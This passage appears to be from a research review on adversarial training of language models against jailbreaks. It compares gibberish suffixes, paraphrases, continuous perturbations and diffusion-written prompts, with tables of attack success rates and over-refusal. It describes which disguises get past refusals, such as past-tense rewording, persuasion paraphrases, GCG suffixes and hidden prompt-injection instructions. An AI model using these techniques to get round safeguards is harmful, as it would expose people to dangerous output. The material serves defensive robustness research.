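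### Diversity or fluency

Nearly all of these training sets were fluent, so fluency can't explain why some worked so much better than others. Rainbow Teaming and Stable-GFlowNet both produce readable prompts, but the original GFlowNet attacker succeeded with 64.1% of its prompts against a model trained on Rainbow Teaming's prompts and 0.03% against a model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's.

Fluent prompts can also be nearly identical to one another. The WildTeaming paper tested its own method, PAIR and Liu's AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B. Each broke the model on about 90% of requests or more, with average perplexities between 8.7 and 13.7. The paper then gave each method 30 tries per request and measured how often it found at least one distinct successful attack, at least two, and so on up to five. These five rates averaged 88.1% for WildTeaming, 59.5% for PAIR and 19.4% for AutoDAN. A method that always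 found one attack and never a second would average 20%, so AutoDAN almost never found a second. A developer who collected thousands of AutoDAN's prompts would have very few different disguises for each request.

A repetitive attacker may also find a weakness that few other models share. Lee and colleagues tried REINFORCE's prompt, which worked on Gemma-2b-it, on ten other models. Its success rate was 91% on one and 0% on the other nine. The varied prompts from the full GFlowNet method had success rates between 23% and 77% on all ten. These results concern attacks, but they suggest that varied prompts expose weaknesses common to many models, which other attackers will probably find too.

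Some fluency is still necessary, because an attacker model with no fluency constraint can start producing meaningless text. Kwon and colleagues trained the same attacker with different constraints and counted the distinct attacks it found. It found none with no constraint, 20 with a factor that rewarded text with high probability under a reference model, and 108 with a threshold that rejected only prompts containing very unlikely tokens. An overly strict fluency requirement therefore seems to reduce the diversity of attacks.

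The number of distinct attacks doesn't fully explain the results either. Jailbreak-R1 found 75.3 and the original GFlowNet attacker only 17.7, yet training on the GFlowNet prompts protected the model much better against Stable-GFlowNet. One reason may be that only 7% of Jailbreak-R1's prompts had worked on the target model, compared with 94% of the GFlowNet prompts. Kwon and colleagues used a ready-made copy of Jailbreak-R1 that hadn't trained against this target, so most of its prompts trained the model on refusals it already gave. The two GFlowNet attackers also use closely related training methods, so their prompts may resemble each other. No experiment here varied diversity while holding the success rate and the type of attacker constant, so diversity's separate effect remains uncertain.

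The answers in the training data may matter as well. WildTeaming tested older public datasets that were fluent and included DAN jailbreaks, but a model trained on them answered 66.0% of plain harmful requests, compared with 59.1% for the model with no safety data. Two of those datasets were designed to show which of two answers is better, and WildTeaming suggests that the preferred answer may often have been too poor to imitate.

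## Which kind generalizes better on the same model, and does mixing help?

*MixAT*, by Dékány and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison available, running the same tests on models trained in different ways. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on either gibberish suffixes or paraphrases gave it little all-round protection. With either kind, 77.5% of harmful requests succeeded under at least one test attack. Combining paraphrases with continuous attacks lowered that figure to 15%, and adding some gibberish suffixes lowered it further to 7.5%.

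### Gibberish and paraphrases on Zephyr-7B

Dékány and colleagues tested versions of Zephyr-7B on 40 HarmBench requests, both plain and disguised by six kinds of attack. R2D2 trains the model on gibberish. PAP-AT, their own baseline, trains it to refuse paraphrases that use the 40 persuasion techniques collected by Zeng and colleagues. The table also includes three methods that use continuous attacks. CAT uses only those, while the two versions of MixAT add paraphrases, and one also adds some GCG suffixes. All figures are percentages.

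| Attack | No training | R2D2 | PAP-AT | CAT | MixAT | MixAT + GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 85.0 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| PAP | 87.5 | 65.0 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP | 85.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| AutoDAN (Liu's) | 90.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 85.0 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
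| Human jailbreaks | 100.0 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| At least one of these | 100.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 98.8 | 33.6 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 74.0 | 56.4 |

R2D2 and PAP-AT are vulnerable to different attacks. GCG never succeeded against R2D2, but PAP's paraphrases succeeded on 65% of requests. Against PAP-AT, paraphrases succeeded on 2.5% and GCG's suffixes on 55%. GCG's success rate was 85% against the untrained Zephyr, but the drop to 55% probably has little to do with suffixes, because the untrained model complied with most plain requests and PAP-AT taught it to refuse them. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B already refused most plain requests, and PAP-AT barely changed GCG's success rate against them (from 47.5% to 52.5% for Llama and from 70% to 67.5% for Qwen).

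If each model's own training attack is left out, the other six rates average 24.6% for R2D2 and 25.4% for PAP-AT. By that measure, neither kind of data generalizes better. But with only 40 requests, the standard error of the 77.5% figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.775\times 0.225}{40}}\approx 6.6\text{ points}$$

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 89%, so there could be a difference of 18 points in either direction despite the apparent tie.

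PAP-AT and R2D2 were tied on the first set of requests, but PAP-AT did better on a second. Dékány and colleagues tested both models on 40 harmful requests from XSTest, using plain requests, PAP, TAP and PAIR. At least one of these succeeded on 95% of requests against R2D2 and 15% against PAP-AT. Leaving out GCG favours PAP-AT, but TAP and PAIR were held-out attacks for both models. TAP succeeded on 62.5% of requests against R2D2 and none against PAP-AT, while PAIR succeeded on 87.5% against R2D2 and 2.5% against PAP-AT.

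R2D2's 7.5% against PAIR on HarmBench also looks unusually low. Mazeika and colleagues measured 48%, and *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* reports 40%. It also reports that R2D2 refused harmful commands but answered the same requests when they began with "Could you please". HarmBench's requests are mostly commands, so R2D2 may have learned their grammar as well as their content. R2D2 is therefore probably weaker against fluent attacks than the table suggests, and paraphrases seem to generalize better to other fluent attacks.

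The two models differ in more than their training attacks, because Dékány and colleagues downloaded the finished R2D2 model, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained with a different recipe and more updates. PAP-AT also did badly on some other models. On Qwen2.5-32B, PAIR still succeeded on 92.5% of requests after PAP-AT, and PAP itself on 35%.

### Continuous attacks

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoids the search for tokens by slightly shifting their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model. If E(x) stands for the embeddings of a harmful request and δ for the perturbation, each step of the attack is

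$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta\big(y_{\text{harm}}\mid E(x)+\delta^{t}\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction to move each number in the embeddings to make the harmful answer more likely. The attack moves each number a small distance η in that direction, while a limit ε keeps each token's embedding close to its original position. After ten steps, the trainer updates the model to refuse the perturbed request. One example takes ten forward and ten backward passes, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward passes for R2D2.

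The perturbations seem essential. When the same researchers fine-tuned the small model Gemma to refuse plain harmful requests, using a related loss but no perturbations, it became no more robust.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the numbers passed between a model's layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reasoned that these numbers represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so perturbing them might remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly. They perturbed the embeddings and four layers spread through the model, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded on 14.3% of requests after ordinary refusal training and 3.3% when training included both kinds of perturbation. GCG's success rate fell from 3.9% to 0.9%.

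Sheshadri and colleagues also compared R2D2 with embedding perturbations on Llama-2-7B-chat, averaging three training runs for each. GCG succeeded less often against R2D2 (0.7% vs. 1.9%), but PAIR succeeded more often (6.5% vs. 3.0%). Both training methods left the model much harder to attack, perhaps because Llama 2 had already undergone extensive safety training.

In Dékány and colleagues' tests, CAT worked well against GCG and human jailbreaks but much less well against attacks that reword the request. After CAT, GCG succeeded on 7.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B, while PAIR, which rewords the request, succeeded on 70%. This is probably because CAT moves the embedding of each token in the plain request a short distance, which can't produce a paraphrase with different words, a different length and a new pretext. Continuous attacks are therefore a better substitute in training for gibberish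 suffixes than for paraphrases.

The exact size of this weakness is uncertain because the attacks involve randomness. When Dékány and colleagues attacked a published CAT model three times, PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. The share of requests on which at least one of the tested attacks succeeded ranged from 40% to 70%.

Their LAT results depended heavily on the training settings. One version of Zephyr answered 93.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. In another version, that rate fell to 52.5%, but the MMLU score fell to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. For Llama-3-8B, the rate was 40% for the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had published and 67.5% for the one that Dékány and colleagues trained. Poor tuning may therefore explain part of LAT's weakness in their comparison.

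CAT can also make a model less helpful. Fu and Wang measured how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older reference model. After CAT, this rate fell from 91% to 77% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 16% for Mistral-7B. PAIR succeeded in at most about 15% of attempts on each of the six models they trained, but a model that answers ordinary questions poorly may also answer harmful ones poorly.

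Fu and Wang tried to reduce this loss by adding a penalty on the model's embedding matrix, which their theory links to robustness. The penalty discourages the matrix from stretching some directions much more than others. For Vicuna-7B, it raised the preference rate from 37% to 65% but slightly weakened protection. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the preference rate from 46% to 30%.

### Perturbing the paraphrases

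MixAT applies continuous attacks to paraphrases as well as to plain requests. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of a request x, the space that MixAT adds to training is

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\}$$

where x′ + δ means the paraphrase's embeddings after a perturbation. By default, each training batch has a 50% chance of using paraphrases and a 50% chance of using plain requests, and the trainer perturbs the embeddings in both cases.

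Dékány and colleagues compared this with DualAT, which alternates between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed plain requests:

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{DualAT}}(x)=R(x)\cup\{x+\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\}$$

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose prompts were points on a line, with a plain request at 0, paraphrases at −7 and 10, and perturbations that move a prompt by up to 2. DualAT would train on the interval from −2 to 2 and on the single points −7 and 10. MixAT would also cover the intervals from −9 to −5 and from 8 to 12. A new paraphrase at 9 would fall inside MixAT's training region but outside DualAT's.

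Perturbation can also make a paraphrase useful for training when the target model already refuses it. Shifting the paraphrase's embeddings to make a harmful answer more likely raises the loss, so the model has more to learn from the example.

When half the batches used paraphrases, the at-least-one ASR was 15% for MixAT and 22.5% for DualAT, a difference of only three requests. A stronger test varied the share of paraphrases from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points. MixAT had the lower rate at eight of the nine settings, and its average was 13.9%, compared with 37.8% for DualAT.

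The clearest evidence comes from two models trained only on paraphrases, one with perturbations and one without. The model without them, PAP-AT, had an at-least-one attack success rate of 77.5%, compared with 12.5% for the model trained on perturbed paraphrases. Perturbation also reduced the success rate of human jailbreaks from 57.5% to 10% and that of GCG from 55% to 2.5%, although neither model had seen a gibberish suffix in training.

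Hu and colleagues found a similar effect with prompts from a diffusion model. They tested Llama-3-8B with best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request until one works. It succeeded on 88% of requests after training on the fluent prompts alone, but on none when training also perturbed the prompts' embeddings. The same change reduced GCG's success rate from 20% to 8%.

To illustrate why the combination helps, Dékány and colleagues compared the embeddings of several attacks on one request. The perturbed paraphrase was the least similar to the original request and was closer overall to the GCG examples. This comparison is only illustrative because it covers a handful of prompts. In another example, perturbing a paraphrase that had already worked made the model repeat a single word, so perturbation doesn't always strengthen an attack.

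### Adding gibberish and changing the model

GCG remained the most successful attack against MixAT on Zephyr, with a 12.5% success rate. Dékány and colleagues therefore tried a version in which 10% of the training samples had GCG suffixes, 45% were paraphrases and 45% were plain requests. They applied continuous perturbations to all of the samples. The table gives the at-least-one ASR on each model they trained.

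| Model | No training | CAT | PAP-AT | MixAT | MixAT + GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 52.5% | |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% | |

MixAT did better than CAT and PAP-AT on all six models, by margins that chance can't easily explain. Its weakest result was on Mistral-7B, where GCG still succeeded on 40% of requests and PAIR on 25%. The result on Qwen2.5-32B is more encouraging for larger models, especially because PAP-AT had failed there with the same paraphrases, which became useful once training perturbed them.

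The benefit of adding GCG suffixes to the training data is less certain for any single model, since it amounts to three or four requests out of 40. But the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell on all three models that Dékány and colleagues tested, from 22 of 120 overall to 11. Most of the gain was against GCG itself, whose success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 22.5% to 2.5%. PAIR succeeded on two more requests on both Zephyr and Llama-3-8B, which could easily be chance.

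Gibberish suffixes therefore add protection mainly against other gibberish attacks, even when mixed with fluent prompts. A developer who expects optimized suffixes and has no filter might still find training on gibberish worth roughly eight times the cost.

A larger test supports the main ranking. On 240 HarmBench requests, plain requests and four fluent attacks together succeeded on 56.2% of requests against CAT and 6.7% against MixAT. These attacks never succeeded against MixAT on the original 40 requests but sometimes did on the larger set, so the zeros in the table don't mean the model resists every fluent attack. Dékány and colleagues left GCG out of the larger test because it would have taken six days on one A100 for each model.

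Hu and colleagues independently tested the models trained with MixAT and GCG on 100 JailbreakBench requests. GCG, PAIR and best-of-N attacks each succeeded on 2% to 4% of requests against Llama-3-8B and at most 5% against Qwen2.5-14B, but prompts written by a diffusion model succeeded on about three-quarters.

### Fixed attacks and fresh ones

The standard MixAT method computes new attacks as the model changes. Fixing all the attacks in advance roughly doubled the at-least-one ASR on Llama-3-8B and raised it from 15% to 25% on Zephyr. Dékány and colleagues' text and detailed results differ by one request on two of the rates, with 12.5% or 15% for the standard Zephyr model and 52.5% or 55% for the Llama model trained on fixed attacks. The Zephyr difference may arise because some of their tests leave out human jailbreaks.

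On Llama-3-8B, the fixed version also answered more harmless XSTest requests (56% compared with 40%), so some of its greater vulnerability could reflect weaker training overall. But the loss of protection was large, with PAIR's success rate rising from 2.5% to 30%.

The perturbations, rather than the paraphrases, probably go out of date, since the paraphraser doesn't adapt to the target model. Work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, suggests that saved text lasts better. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) had an attacker model refine each hidden instruction over 240 attempts while Llama-3.1-8B trained against the results. They then trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on the saved instructions. Within 800 attempts, TAP succeeded on 12.5% of test cases against the larger model, compared with 90.1% against an earlier defence trained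 on simple templates.

Part of that improvement came from a new training loss. With the earlier defence's loss, the saved instructions reduced TAP's success rate only to 46.5%. These estimates are more precise than those for MixAT because they come from 1,024 test cases. The 95% confidence interval for the 12.5% figure is 10.5% to 14.7%.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on readable attacks also helped against gibberish ones. GCG succeeded 15.4% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B trained on simple templates, and 5.8% of the time when the model was trained on the refined instructions with the same loss. PAP-AT showed no such benefit on similar models. One possible reason for the difference is that a model defending against prompt injection has to ignore every instruction in the untrusted text, whether or not a suffix follows it.

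Chen and colleagues had less success with continuous attacks. After training on each of six versions, hidden instructions in a standard test succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% after training on simple templates. One version also cut the model's score on a difficult knowledge test from 46.7% to 25.9%. But the standard test used fixed attacks, which the template-trained model already resisted. Attacks adapted to that model succeeded in more than 84% of cases, and Chen and colleagues don't report how the models trained on continuous attacks did against adaptive ones. Training on continuous attacks can therefore damage a model, but it might still help against stronger attackers.

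### Over-refusal

R2D2 and PAP-AT have the same at-least-one ASR on HarmBench, but R2D2 answers 33.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, while PAP-AT answers 94%. R2D2 also answers 30% of 40 simple commands such as "Tell me a story", compared with 97.5% for PAP-AT and MixAT. Some of R2D2's resistance to attacks probably comes from refusing too much in general.

MMLU can miss this problem partly because researchers usually run it without the chat template, the formatting that separates a user's message from the model's answer. Deployed chatbots always use the template. R2D2 scored 56.1% without the template and 47.8% with it, while Zephyr without the adversarial training scored about 56% either way.

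MixAT answered 74% of the XSTest requests, a rate between those of R2D2 and PAP-AT. That figure is unstable, since three training runs differing only in random seed gave 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%. The 56.4% for MixAT with GCG is therefore weak evidence that GCG's gibberish suffixes make over-refusal worse. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, adding these suffixes slightly raised compliance with harmless requests, to about 47% on both.

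On the newer models, MixAT's over-refusal is harder to attribute to chance. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B trained with MixAT each answered 40% of the XSTest requests, and Qwen2.5-32B answered 47%. The same models trained with PAP-AT answered 72% to 92%. A developer who chose MixAT for its low attack success rates would have to accept many more refusals of harmless requests or find a way to reduce them.

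One remedy is to weaken the training after it has finished. Dékány and colleagues trained small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, and left the model's original parameters unchanged. The final parameters are

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

where W₀ holds the original parameters, A and B are the trained matrices, and λ is normally 1. On Zephyr, values of λ between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the protection with little loss of utility, while values above 1 made the model refuse too much. A developer can therefore adjust the balance without training again.

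Perturbing plain requests may contribute to the over-refusal. On Zephyr, training only on perturbed plain requests gave 45.6% compliance on XSTest, while training only on perturbed paraphrases gave 93.6%, almost the same as PAP-AT. Plain harmful requests are short, like XSTest's harmless ones, so teaching a model to refuse everything near them could make it refuse harmless questions with similar wording. However, mixtures of the two gave erratic results, and Dékány and colleagues tried the paraphrase-only version only on Zephyr.

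PAP-AT's 94% shows only that it rarely refuses plain harmless questions. Dékány and colleagues did not test harmless prompts written in PAP's style, so the model could have the same hidden over-refusal as the WildTeaming models trained without harmless look-alikes.

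## Why might natural prompts generalize further than optimized ones?

Training on natural prompts might protect a model more broadly because they expose weaknesses that many models share, whereas an optimizer like GCG finds weaknesses specific to the model it attacks. Hu and colleagues proposed this explanation in February 2026 and based Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) on it. Models trained with DAT resisted one kind of natural prompt much better than earlier models did. But those test prompts came from the same generator as DAT's training data, and against other attacks DAT did no better than MixAT with GCG.

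### Two sources of error

Let q̃ stand for the distribution of natural prompts paired with harmful answers. Ideally, adversarial training would lower the worst-case loss averaged over this whole distribution:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the harmful answer, and δ is a perturbation from the allowed set Δ. Nobody can compute this expectation over all natural text, so developers use the average over a finite training set. Hu and colleagues point out that training can then fall short because the training set covers natural prompts poorly (approximation error) or because the attack fails to find the worst perturbation near each prompt (optimization error).

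Continuous methods such as CAT mainly reduce the optimization error, because they search hard around each training request but add no new wordings.

### Refusals that fail in the past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) describes a simple case of poor coverage. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past, with up to 20 versions of each. The table shows how often the target models gave a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.

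| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

A single past-tense version succeeded on 57% of requests against GPT-4o, so most of the increase came from the change of tense rather than repeated attempts. Success rates for 20 attempts were lower under a second judge, Llama-3-70B, at 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2.

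With GPT-4 as the judge, R2D2 was the most vulnerable of the eight models in the main test, as we would expect if training on GCG's gibberish suffixes doesn't protect against naturally worded attacks. But GPT-4o was nearly as vulnerable, so the failure isn't limited to models trained on such suffixes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on the other 50. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of harmless borderline requests rose from 3% to 22%. At 2%, the rates were 24% and 6%. The model easily learned to refuse past-tense requests when trained on examples, so it probably failed originally because its training data lacked such examples.

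Later models had the same weakness. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, wrote 60 harmful prompts in English and Hausa and put each into different tenses. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, all since superseded, gave unsafe answers to 84% of the past-tense prompts, 60% of the present-tense ones and 43% of the future-tense ones. The high present-tense rate suggests that many of the prompts were milder than those in the 2024 test. Some were about cheating in exams. Translation had no consistent effect. GPT-5.1 answered safely less often in Hausa than in English (31% compared with 45%), while Claude did so more often (45% compared with 37%).

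Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar gap without choosing a particular disguise. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024), they had a model without safety training write harmful answers, then asked GPT-4o for questions that would lead to those answers, without instructing it to evade refusals. For 82% of the original requests, at least one question got a harmful answer from GPT-4. But each request had up to 100 answers, with 10 questions per answer, so the success rate of a single question could be much lower. The questions also contain details from the harmful answers, so they aren't a random sample of what users would ask.

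### Data-specific and model-specific prompts

Hu and colleagues call a prompt data-specific if it is likely to draw a harmful answer under the distribution of natural text. Because language models learn from overlapping data, such a prompt should work on many of them. A model-specific prompt is unlikely to draw a harmful answer under that distribution but likely to draw one from a particular model. They score a prompt x for a model with parameters θ by adding up the probabilities of all harmful answers together with the prompt:

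$$\tilde p_\theta(x)=\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}p_\theta(x,y)$$

A data-specific prompt scores roughly equally high across models and under natural text, while a model-specific prompt scores much higher on one model than on another.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* classes both GCG and best-of-N as model-specific attacks. GCG's search follows one model's gradients, and nothing in its loss favours natural text. The resulting string almost never precedes a harmful answer in ordinary writing, so shared training data is no reason to expect a second model to respond to it in the same way. In tests of attacks made for Llama-3-8B on five other models, diffusion-written prompts succeeded far more often than either GCG or best-of-N. On GPT-5, diffusion prompts succeeded on 53% of requests and GCG suffixes from a Llama model on 4%. The paper still calls for more explicit study of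 the distinction between model-specific attacks and others.

The formula's score, p(x, y), is the probability of the prompt as text multiplied by the probability of the answer given the prompt. Suppose a natural prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and gets a harmful answer 10% of the time. Its score is 10⁻⁴¹. A prompt with a gibberish suffix might have a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰ and always get a harmful answer. Its score would be 10⁻¹²⁰, which is far lower even though it works more often on that model. The formula therefore mostly measures how natural a prompt is, while the verbal definition is about how widely it works.

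Unnatural prompts can in fact work widely. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models and tested them on other requests and models. They explain transfer by what a suffix does inside the model. Averaging a model's activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones gives a refusal direction v. If a is the activation for a request alone and a′ the activation with the suffix added, the suffix's push away from refusal is

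$$\Delta^{\text{push}}=\langle a,v\rangle-\langle a',v\rangle$$

Suffixes that pushed activations further from the refusal direction transferred more often. Requests whose activations were less aligned with that direction were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one was a very weak predictor of transfer.

Transfer also depends on the target. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, a less resistant model, than suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, suffixes made for Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% against GPT-4o. How model-specific a suffix appears therefore depends on which other models it is tested on.

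Even if natural prompts transfer better between models, a developer who trains one model needs protection that transfers between attacks. The two kinds of transfer could be connected, because many different attackers are likely to find a weakness that comes from shared data. But a model could also learn to refuse widely effective prompts by recognizing their generator's writing style. The experiments with DAT are needed to distinguish these possibilities.

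### How DAT works and what its bound assumes

DAT addresses both kinds of error. A diffusion model writes new prompts for harmful answers, and CAT's continuous attacks perturb each prompt's embeddings. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAT}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,y,y_{\text{refuse}})\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

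where D_harm is a set of harmful answers, p_diff is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts, and L_adv contains the away and toward terms. L_KL is the KL penalty on ordinary prompts. Hu and colleagues put almost no limit on the size of the perturbations and instead limited the number of steps, to 20 for Llama-3-8B. The perturbed embeddings may therefore end up far from the original prompt.

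They prove that training on diffusion prompts approximates training on natural ones if the diffusion model is accurate enough. The accuracy condition uses total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. If this distance averages at most ε over harmful answers, and the loss always lies between −M and M, then

$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

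where R_diff is the expected loss on prompts from the diffusion model. The reason is that replacing one distribution with the other moves at most a share ε of the probability, and moving a prompt's worth of probability can change the loss by at most 2M. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. If the distributions have no prompts in common, ε is 1 and the bound is 2M, which is true of any two numbers between −M and M.

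The bound is therefore useful only when ε is small, and Hu and colleagues don't measure ε. Their training also doesn't fully meet the bound's other conditions. The away term has no lower limit unless it is clipped, and they removed CAT's loss thresholds because robustness improved without them. The bound also applies to the diffusion model's whole distribution, but DAT trains on only the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour. This selection changes the distribution, and using so few prompts adds sampling error that the bound doesn't include.

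Even a model whose average loss is close to ideal can fail on rare prompts. If one natural prompt in 1,000 still worked, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 JailbreakBench behaviours. The table shows the attack success rates on Llama-3-8B and the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered. For the direct attack, they sampled 1,000 answers to each unmodified request.

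| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Diffusion prompts | At least one | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT + GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
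| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

At least one attack succeeded on 36% of behaviours against DAT, compared with 77% against MixAT with GCG and 88% against CAT. These differences are too large to be due to chance. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 18%, 75% and 93%, respectively.

Nearly all of DAT's advantage comes from the attack that uses diffusion prompts. The share of behaviours that at least one of the other four attacks breaks must lie between the highest of their individual success rates and the sum of those rates. That range is 8% to 18% for DAT, 4% to 10% for MixAT with GCG, and 13% to 17% for CAT, so DAT has no clear lead over either method on these four attacks.

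The training and test behaviours came from different datasets, but the same diffusion model generated the prompts for both. DAT's success could therefore be another case of a model learning to resist the attack that supplied its training data, as happened with AdvPrompter and in Kwon and colleagues' comparison. The diffusion attack also had far more attempts than some others, with 1,024 prompts compared with PAIR's 20 steps. Hu and colleagues didn't test past-tense or translated requests, although models' failures on such requests motivated the method.

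They suggest that MixAT resists diffusion prompts poorly because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. But that version of MixAT trained on far more paraphrases than GCG suffixes, and a separate model wrote the paraphrases without using the target model. By the verbal definition, the paraphrases should be closer to data-specific prompts, yet they failed to protect the model, which is evidence against a simple division between natural and optimized data. Perhaps the paraphrases covered too few kinds of wording, or perhaps familiarity with the generator matters more than naturalness.

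Training on diffusion prompts without perturbations helped against other attacks. GCG's success rate fell from 39% to 20% and PAIR's from 30% to 13%, although the training data contained no gibberish and nothing written by PAIR. Some of this improvement may come from better refusal of plain requests, because the direct attack's success rate also fell, from 33% to 4%. Best-of-N still succeeded on most behaviours, so natural prompts alone didn't provide broad protection.

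DAT also made the model less helpful, reducing the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered from 66.0% to 46.4%. CAT had the same effect, and training on unperturbed diffusion prompts reduced the rate only to 53.6%, so the perturbations may account for much of the over-refusal. When Hu and colleagues varied the training settings, DAT resisted diffusion prompts better than CAT and MixAT at similar levels of compliance. They didn't make this comparison for the other attacks.

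### Errors by the judge

DAT used the same automated judge, StrongREJECT, to choose its training prompts and to determine which test attacks succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which shares an author with the DAT paper, examined 6,642 answers that this judge rated above 0.5 for harmfulness, the threshold in the DAT tests. Human reviewers considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). The study also found that best-of-N benefits unusually heavily from false positives, because it gives the judge so many chances to make a mistake.

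If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each. The 88% for best-of-N and the rates for diffusion prompts could both be too high for this reason. The ranking might still hold, since the same judge scored every model, but the number of false alarms can vary with a model's style of answer.

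Results for DAT appear to come only from the group that developed it. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, trained the same kind of generator further against its targets. Their main tests include CAT and LAT but not DAT, so it is unknown how well DAT would resist a diffusion attacker that adapts to it.

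### Natural prompts or effective ones

Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective diffusion prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, to test whether the choice of prompts matters. When the two models complied equally often with harmless requests, the first resisted diffusion attacks on 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for the second. They conclude that the training prompts must be both natural and likely to draw harmful answers.

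This experiment varies the prompts' effectiveness rather than their fluency. The diffusion model wrote both sets of prompts, and Hu and colleagues don't report the perplexity of either set. A simpler explanation for the result is that a model learns little from refusing prompts it already refuses, which would apply equally to gibberish. GCG suffixes are often effective too, but the experiment doesn't include a model trained on suffixes with the same success rate and perturbations. The filter also selects prompts that work on the target model, so it may favour weaknesses specific to that model as well as those it shares with other models.

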